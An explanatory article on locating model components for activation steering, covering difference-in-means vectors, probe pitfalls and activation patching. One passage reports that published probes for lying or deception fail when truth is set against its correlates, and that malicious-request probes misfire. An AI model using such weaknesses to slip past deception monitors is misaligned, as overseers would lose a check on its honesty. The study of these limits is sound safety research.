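# Locating the components that carry a concept before steering a language model

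## Components, concepts and steering in a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the parameters set during training). For example, adding a vector to the model's internal state can make its text more cautious or make it write in verse. The person steering must choose which vector to add, how strongly, and where. Choosing where is hard because a model has thousands of possible places. One way to choose is localization, which means identifying the parts of the model that carry the concept and steering there.

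### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, often a list of several thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack it holds only a learned vector for the token at that position, and each layer then adds something to it. Write h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the output of that layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) for the output of its MLP block. With the normalization steps left out, the rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the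 Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give for a standard layer is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and, for a model with L layers,

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L).

The final state is a sum with one term per block. Most localization methods depend on this, because an experimenter can record a single term, replace or delete it, and let the rest of the model recompute. But each term depends on what earlier blocks added, so changing a(2) also changes later terms such as m(5).

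Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to the size of the stream. In a model that generates text, a head can use only the current position and earlier ones. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and a(ℓ) is the sum of their outputs.

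An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, then applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. It processes each position separately, so if an instruction contains the word "verse", only attention heads can carry that information to the position where the answer begins.

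A *component* is any part of the model whose output an experimenter can record and replace: a head, an MLP block, or the residual stream at one layer. Its *activations* are its values for a particular input.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Experimenters usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, partly because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. They also use log-probabilities because those of the tokens in an answer add up to the log-probability of the whole answer.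 For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a log-probability of about −4.6. Experimenters can therefore measure how far an edit has shifted a model from one complete answer towards another.

### A concept as a direction

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ in one concept and in as little else as possible. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method for choosing which heads to steer, gives the pair "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" These prompts differ in a single word, but the answers differ from beginning to end. Somewhere between the instruction and the answer, the activations of the two runs must diverge in a way that produces prose in one and verse in the other.

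Here, a concept is a property of the input or intended output that the model has learned to represent, such as "answer in verse" or "this statement is true". The residual stream at one position is a list of d numbers, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. A model represents a concept as a direction if there is a fixed vector v in that space such that the stream lies further along v the more strongly the concept is present. The idea is older than transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to a 2013 finding that the word vectors for "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector stood for gender.

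Researchers now mostly study directions rather than single neurons (the individual numbers in an activation vector), because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so pushing the stream along one also moves it a little along others.

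If a concept is a direction v, one can measure it by projecting the stream onto v and change it by adding a multiple of v. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations, tests only whether the concept can be measured.

Researchers disagree about how widely models represent concepts linearly. The strong claim, that they represent every concept linearly, has clear counterexamples. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. The weak claim, that models represent some concepts linearly, has many supporting cases, but these don't show whether the next concept someone wants to steer is linear. The result also depends on how the concept is defined. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from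 white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is definite only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. They also point out that the best-known mathematical arguments for linear concepts apply only to the last layer. Steering usually happens in earlier layers, where the support is empirical.

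A direction that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The direction may reflect something that merely accompanied the concept in the examples, which better examples can fix. Or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, in which case better examples won't help.

### The steering vector and its coefficient

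The commonest way to find v is the difference in means. Run the model on many prompts that have the concept and many that lack it, record the activations at one place, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

In the running example, μ₊ is the average activation over prompts that ask for verse, and μ₋ is the average over the matching prompts that ask for prose. Without this matching, the verse prompts might all be about love and the prose prompts all about tax, and v would also contain the difference between those topics. When each question appears once in each group, its topic largely cancels.

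Steering then adds the vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the activation at the chosen place during a new run:

h ← h + αv

In a toy stream of two numbers, if the verse prompts average (3, 1) and the prose prompts average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, a stream of (1, 4) becomes (2, 4). The second number doesn't change because its average is the same for verse and prose.

The same update can be applied to a single head's output, with v computed from that head's activations. Because heads add their outputs to the stream, steering a head amounts to adding a vector to the stream at that layer. Choosing a different head in the same layer therefore changes the vector that is added.

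If the steering coefficient α is too small, the answer stays in prose, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why, first in a simplified model and then for transformers. As α grows, most tokens become more likely, peak and then become less likely, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. A useful range lies in between, where the concept is becoming more likely to appear and the model still has a varied choice of words. Even a small coefficient increases the model's error on ordinary text. Near zero, this increase is roughly proportional to the square of α, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples it.

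At the other extreme, αv is so large that the prompt has almost no effect on the logits. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before computing them, which leaves little besides the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows, the logits converge to values that depend only on v. In their experiments at α = 200, a vector for joy put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely next tokens.

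Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts that the probability of the target concept keeps rising with α before it levels off, but measurements on generated text often show a peak instead. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tried coefficients from 1 to 20, the expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found the peak at about 0.4 of the range of strengths it tested, and fluency collapsed beyond that point. These results are compatible with the theory because it concerns the probabilities of single tokens, whereas a judge of generated text needs a readable passage in which to find the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw runs depart from the predicted curve when punctuation marks became the most likely tokens.

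### The choice of site

The intervention site is the component, layer and token positions at which someone applies the vector. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. With a 20-token prompt, that makes 20,480 combinations of head and position, not counting the MLP blocks or the residual stream at each layer. Steering often involves several heads at once, and there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten heads out of 1,024, which is too many to test them all.

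The coefficient must be searched separately at each site, since the right value at one may be wrong at another. Both the length of v and the typical length of the stream vary from layer to layer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a project that moves a model's prose between calm and storm, therefore sets the strength relative to the average length of the stream at each layer. Although it considers only whole layers, its 28 layers and 8 strengths still give 224 configurations to score. The middle layers at high strength gave the most control, but coherence suffered at high strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes two candidate layers from earlier work, tries whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at each, refines the best in steps of 0.1, and keeps the setting that expresses the trait most strongly with a coherence score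 of at least 75. This search is shorter, but it can find a good site only if the earlier work had already identified one.

Localization could be a more principled shortcut, but whether it works depends on keeping two questions separate. The first is which components carry the concept when the model runs normally, so that the instruction "Respond in verse" takes effect through them. The second is which site gives an edit the best control over the concept. The architecture doesn't guarantee that both questions have the same answer. Suppose that a few heads in layer 12 bring the word "verse" to the position where the answer starts. Editing those heads might work well. But every later layer adds to the same stream, so adding a vector at layer 18 might also produce verse without changing those heads.

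*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats explaining a behavior and finding where to edit it as separate goals with separate tests. An explanation should be faithful to the original model and understandable to a person, while a steering site should, above all, give good results on the task. Barez and colleagues add that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control.

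Causal mediation analysis, the standard tool for the question about normal operation, comes from medical statistics. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from the effect relayed through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself act on the disease. The indirect effect is the change that would follow from withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Doctors can rarely measure this because no patient is both treated and untreated, but researchers can run a language model under both conditions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting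 Neural NLP*, did this to study attention heads and neurons as mediators of gender bias. In GPT-2 small, on sentences in which they swapped "she" for "he", intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. They chose mediation analysis because probes showed only that activations correlated with a property, not that those activations affected the model's predictions.

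## Why a concept that can be read from activations may not be used

A probe can accurately detect a concept at a place where the model does not use it. Probes are an easy way to look for a concept because they need only recorded activations and labels, and some steering methods choose attention heads by probe accuracy.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for "this statement is true", a researcher runs the model on true and false statements and records the activation h at one place, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 14. The model's weights stay fixed. The probe consists of a weight vector w and a number b, and it estimates the probability that the statement is true as

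p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The trained probe defines a flat boundary through activation space. The researcher then measures its accuracy, which is the share of activations from new statements that fall on the correct side.

This number should be compared with a baseline. If two thirds of the statements are true, always answering "true" scores 67 percent. Accuracy well above the baseline shows that, for this kind of text, the activations at that place vary with the concept in a way that a flat boundary can capture. It doesn't show whether later layers respond to that variation, and it doesn't identify a single direction to steer along. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) sorted a model's medical errors into three kinds using either probe weights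 or differences in means. The two methods found different directions but were almost equally accurate, at 51.2 and 51.5 percent.

### Three ways accuracy can mislead

A probe may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label from the same 45, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity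 of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

Researchers still use random labels, but not always to test the same thing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe with its own attention step to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. It reached 87.98 percent, against 28.24 percent for an identical probe trained on random labels. However, if each question gets an independent random label, there is no rule that applies to new questions, so even a probe capable of working out the real answers itself would fail on the random ones. The layers at which a probe succeeds can be better evidence. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes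 recovered the correct result of a calculation more than 90 percent of the time, even when the model gave a wrong answer. A probe that did the arithmetic itself should also succeed in early layers, where the input numbers are already available. These probes were accurate only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had at least partly computed the result.

A probe, like a steering direction, may learn a correlate of the concept from its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on three new datasets. Each dataset set truth against one likely correlate: how probable the answer is, whether the persona the model is playing believes it, or whether it follows instructions. In one example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the true answer, "(13)",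 breaks it while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, so the main fault lay in the earlier probes' training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

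One check is to change the concept in the input and see whether the probe's output changes to match, without retraining. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) calls this strong decodability, and calls accuracy on data like the training data weak decodability. Another check is to hold constant whatever the probe may be detecting instead of the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat the control probes.

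Even a probe that passes these checks may read information that no later part of the model uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, about the same as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors reduced probe accuracy to between 60 and 63 percent, where guessing gives 50.

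In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Probes had detected the beginnings of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy essentially unchanged, going from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues edited the activations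 just before the final word prediction, so earlier layers may already have used the information about where phrases begin.

A single probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B by splitting the model's activations into thousands of learned feature directions. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer when changed slightly. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random features. The gap between the first two groups was smaller on held-out statements, where the three figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 percent.

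### Recent cases where reading and control come apart

People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss realized by closing the account. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction and uses it. They computed a vector at layer 18 as the difference in mean activations between open-account and closed-account prompts, using 756 pairs. As expected, the closed-account prompt lay further along this vector in 91.1 percent of another 756 pairs and in 92.9 percent of 28 pairs written by another model.

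Walsh and Barkett then added the vector at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At every strength from −50 to +150, the median change in both answers was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs at −50, where it should have fallen if the vector controlled the wager. Without steering, prompts whose activations lay further along the vector got larger wagers, but this link nearly disappeared after they controlled for differences in the prompts. Within matched pairs, the difference along the vector had almost no correlation with the difference in wager (r = 0.072) or risk level (r = 0.001).

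Liu studied what the paper calls overthinking, in which Llama-3.1-8B gets a medical question right in at least six of ten sampled attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in another. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 percent accuracy, which is a weak signal because always guessing the more common class gives 66.7 percent. Liu tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors on a test set of 1,273 questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. The probe's confidence on a question did not predict whether steering would help with it (r = −0.002, p = 0.97).

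A direction can affect a model's accuracy and still be useless for correcting its errors. Deleting the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas deleting random directions on a subset of 300 questions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. By Liu's measure, about 88 percent of the overthinking vector was common to all kinds of error, so pushing along it may also disturb the reasoning behind correct answers.

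The gap can also vary between models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". They computed a vector for each parent concept and measured accuracy and causality. *Accuracy* is the share of items whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. *Causality* is the share of edits that succeed. To change the parent of "Paris" from France to Germany, for example, they subtracted the France vector from the activation of "Paris", added the Germany vector, and counted the edit as a success if Germany became more probable than France.

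| Model | Locations (accuracy / causality) | Persons | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

For organisms, Qwen3 14B comes close to or beats Llama 3.1 8B on accuracy, but its edits succeed less than a quarter as often. Both of the study's controls support the measurements. Shuffling the parent labels cut accuracy from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02, and in Llama 3.1 8B random directions of the same length gave a causality of 0.0014, against 0.56 for the real vectors. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that all four models had answered correctly, so the low scores don't mean that Qwen3 14B ignores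 these relations. They mean that the vectors capture little of what the model uses to answer.

### A direction that does control behavior

The language a model answers in is a clear example of a concept that can be both read and controlled. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran parallel sentences in two languages through seven models, used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each layer's activations varied most, and kept the direction that best separated the languages. On English prompts, adding this direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B produced text that was 99.4 percent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 percent for a random vector of the same length. On Chinese prompts, steering towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 percent to 0.1 percent, while the random vector cut it only to 86.6 percent.

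Some of the larger Qwen models also drifted towards English under random vectors, so without the random control, part of that drift would have counted as an effect of the language direction. Deleting the direction in early and middle layers hardly changed the output, but deleting it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 to 17.6 percent. Srivastav concludes that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation of language, and that the model may not strictly need it.

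### What a failed steering attempt leaves open

Steering may fail because the vector is wrong, even though the model uses the concept. In Liu's study, a small neural network trained on the same labels and applied at layer 16 raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025) where fixed vectors had failed. Srivastav compared two vectors at matched sizes. The one from principal components turned English into Chinese in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.2 percent for the one built from contrasting activations.

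Steering may also fail because it is applied in the wrong place or at the wrong strength. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and dipped near layer 12, so someone who tried only layer 12 could have concluded that the language direction had little effect. One of Liu's vectors raised accuracy by 1.5 points at a coefficient of 1.5, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it by 3.8 points at a coefficient of 3.

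Walsh and Barkett tested one vector at one layer and one token position, and they limit their conclusion to that setup. They argue that the vector was not simply too weak, because a negative strength should then have produced at least some reversal, but a vector too weak to have any effect would produce no reversal either. They also asked the model directly whether each account was realized or on paper. Steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, although this check used a slightly different vector and some prompts repeated the instruction. If the vector barely affects the model's answer about the account, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that wagers do not depend on the account's status.

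A positive control helps interpret such failures. Liu used the same code to steer refusals. On 50 borderline prompts, the vector had the expected effect in seven and the opposite effect in none. That rules out broken code, but refusal is an easier target because the first token of the answer largely determines whether the model refuses.

### The evidence a causal claim needs

A causal claim about a direction needs an intervention. Adding the direction tests whether an edit can produce the behavior, while deleting it tests whether the model depends on that direction in a normal run. The deletion test can miss this dependence if other components compensate.

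The intervention needs a matched control that changes the activations by the same amount at the same place. Random directions are the usual choice, but they are a weak control because most of them have little to do with any concept. A stricter control also resembles the direction under test. For example, Tiwari and colleagues removed the same number of features that were aligned with the probe but had little influence on the model's answer.

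Finally, the effect must be specific to the concept. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the deleted property back to BERT as an explicit label and retraining only the final prediction step. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech had reduced word prediction accuracy to 12.3 percent, and the label restored it to 92.7 percent, so the missing property could account for nearly all of the damage. When they deleted grammatical dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information. For steering, the equivalent check is whether everything except the concept stays the same. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B into Chinese on 200 science questions, the reasoning was in Chinese in 98 percent of responses, and accuracy fell from 92.0 to 80.5 percent. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, and accuracy among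 the valid ones was 92.5 percent. At a higher strength, every response was in Chinese, but none contained a valid answer.

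## Activation patching: swapping activations between two prompts

Steering can fail because the chosen direction is wrong. Activation patching avoids this problem by testing a component without a direction. The experimenter copies the component's whole activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. If copying an attention head's output from a run prompted for verse into one prompted for prose makes verse more likely, the head carries information about the request that later parts of the model use.

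### The procedure

For the choice between verse and prose, the steps are as follows.

1. Build a contrast pair, such as "Respond in verse. What is truth?" and "Respond in prose. What is truth?", and check that the model answers each as intended.
2. Run the model on both prompts, store the activations and record the outputs.
3. Run the prose prompt again. At one chosen head, replace the output with the one stored from the verse run, and let everything after it recompute.
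4. Measure how far the output has moved towards verse.
5. Repeat for every other head, and for each token position separately if the position matters.
6. Repeat for many pairs and average the results.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used 50 pairs for each concept, after a second model had checked that the concept was present in one reply and absent from the other. With 50 pairs and 1,024 heads, step 5 takes 51,200 patched runs. Testing each head at each of 20 token positions raises that to about a million, so researchers often use gradient-based estimates instead.

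Position-by-position patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token. If one is longer, an activation taken from "truth" may be patched into the question mark. A quick way to test the code is to run it without patching anything, which should reproduce the original probability exactly. This test comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire.

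Patching can go in either direction. *Denoising* puts an activation that has the concept into a run that lacks it, as in step 3. *Noising* puts an activation that lacks the concept into a run that has it. The names come from experiments with one intact ("clean") prompt and one damaged ("corrupted") prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results, for example when another component compensates for the patched one.

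Denoising is closer to steering, since both introduce a concept into a run that lacks it. But a patch inserts the activation from one closely matched prompt, while steering usually adds an average vector multiplied by a coefficient. A head can therefore score well in patching and still be a poor place to steer.

### The normalized effect

To compare heads, researchers usually express the movement as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

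effect = (patched − baseline) / (target − baseline)

The baseline is the score of the run that receives the activation, and the target is the score of the run that supplies it. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and an effect of 1 means patching this one component moved the score from the baseline to the target.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Take one verse reply and one prose reply, and let the score be the log-probability of the verse reply minus that of the prose reply. The score is −6 on the prose prompt and +6 on the verse prompt. After one head's output from the verse run is patched into the prose run, it is −3. The effect is

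(−3 − (−6)) / (6 − (−6)) = 3/12 = 25%.

Noising uses the same formula with the runs exchanged. If putting the head's prose output into the verse run lowers the score from 6 to 5, the effect is (5 − 6) / (−6 − 6), or about 8 percent.

An effect of 25 percent measures a change in the score, not the share of answers that turn into verse. It raises the score from −6, where the prose reply is about 400 times as probable as the verse reply, to −3, where it is still about 20 times as probable. The effects of all the heads need not add up to 100 percent, because heads interact, and they are often very unequal. When *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched Gemma-4-26B one head at a time on an abstract matching task, most heads had a negligible effect and a few accounted for nearly all of it.

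Effects can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative effect means the patch pushed the output away from the target, and an effect above 1 means it overshot the target. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found an overshoot on multiple-choice questions, where patching part of the activation just before the answer gave the right option a higher logit than it had in the clean run.

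Very large effects can also come from dividing by a small number. Suppose a second pair has a gap of only 0.2 between its two runs, and the patch moves the score by 0.3. Its effect is 150 percent, and averaging that with the 25 percent above gives 87.5 percent. Yet over both pairs, the patch moved the score by a total of only 3.3 against a combined gap of 12.2, or 27 percent. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studied how models count letters, therefore kept only pairs with a gap above 0.5 in which the clean run favored the right answer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues avoid the division and rank heads by their average patched score. The baselines are the same for every head, so subtracting them would not change the ranking.

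With a thousand heads, some will score well by luck. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) randomly flips the signs of the measured effects many times to estimate how large a lucky score can get. It keeps only heads that score above a threshold at which the chance of even one false detection is 5 percent. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of choosing layers on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

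### Causal tracing: where a model recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model recalls facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on 1,000 prompts it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

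They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they repeated each test with ten draws. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. They then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and one token position, let the model finish, and recorded how much of the lost probability returned. They repeated this at every layer and token position to make a map with layers on one axis and tokens on the other.

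Two regions of the map stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which was expected because the model computes its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

Restoring the stream at layer 15 also restores everything that earlier layers wrote at that token, so a strong effect there may not come from layer 15 itself. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored blocks in ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes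 the end of its name.

This was an average, and individual facts differed. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first, "Windows". Someone using the average map to choose a token position would have chosen the wrong one for this prompt.

The location of the strongest effects also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models again showed strong effects in early MLP blocks. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects at the last subject token were in early attention blocks.

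Follow-up tests by Choe and colleagues gave mixed support for the importance of attention in the Qwen models. Restoring a state had nearly the same effect when they held the early attention blocks at their corrupted values, which would suggest that these blocks matter little. But when they deleted the blocks' outputs instead, the results again indicated that attention was important. They attribute the first result to the test not fully suppressing attention. Whichever result is correct, the locations found in GPT-2 are poor evidence about where to look in Qwen.

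### Noise or a matched prompt

Adding noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the token conveyed and gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Researchers can instead replace the key words with comparable ones, for example turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". Both prompts are ordinary text with definite answers, so researchers can score a patch by how far it moves the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

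Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this choice matters. They patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, using 145 matched pairs of facts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was far less distinct with matched prompts, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times as high. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave peaks up to four times as strong as those from noise.

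Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in a task that earlier researchers had mapped in detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. On intact prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the heads still worked normally and attended to "John", which was now the correct name.

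This disruption changes the scores of other heads. A separate group, the S-inhibition heads, steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring this group recovered 104 percent of the effect with matched prompts but only 49 percent with noise, probably because the noise had also disturbed the name movers, which could no longer respond normally to the restored signal. A component can therefore get a low score because the corruption damaged the components that read its output.

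The two methods can even select different heads. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. On this task, Zhang and Nanda found that using matched prompts mostly selected heads that earlier, more detailed studies had identified, while using noise selected largely different ones.

The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation, rather than three, barely lowered the probability of the right answer, leaving little for a patch to restore. In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise had largely fallen out of use, but researchers still use it where matched text is hard to write. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how models judge sources, added noise to a whole passage attributed to an analyst. For images, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaced noise with pairs of natural pictures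 related in meaning.

A matched prompt also helps in choosing a steering site because it tests the difference between verse and prose, which is what a difference-in-means vector represents. If we add noise to the word "verse" instead, the model might answer in prose, ask what the user means or write nonsense, and patching would find whatever repairs that damage.

### What to measure

The three common measures are the probability of the right answer, the difference between the logits of two answers, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions.

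Probability is easy to understand, but how much it changes depends heavily on where the run starts. In the invented example, if the two replies are the only possible ones, scores of −6, −3 and +6 correspond to verse probabilities of 0.2, 4.7 and 99.8 percent. Measured by probability, the head recovers about 4.5 percent of the gap instead of 25. If the run had started at −1.5, the same gain of 3 would have raised the probability from 18 to 82 percent. The head adds 3 to the score in both cases, but its effect on probability looks unimportant in the first and decisive in the second.

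Measuring probability can also miss components that make the correct answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's matched-prompt runs, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, less than their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the average head. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it, they detected both heads. Someone steering the model may want to weaken such heads, or at least avoid strengthening them.

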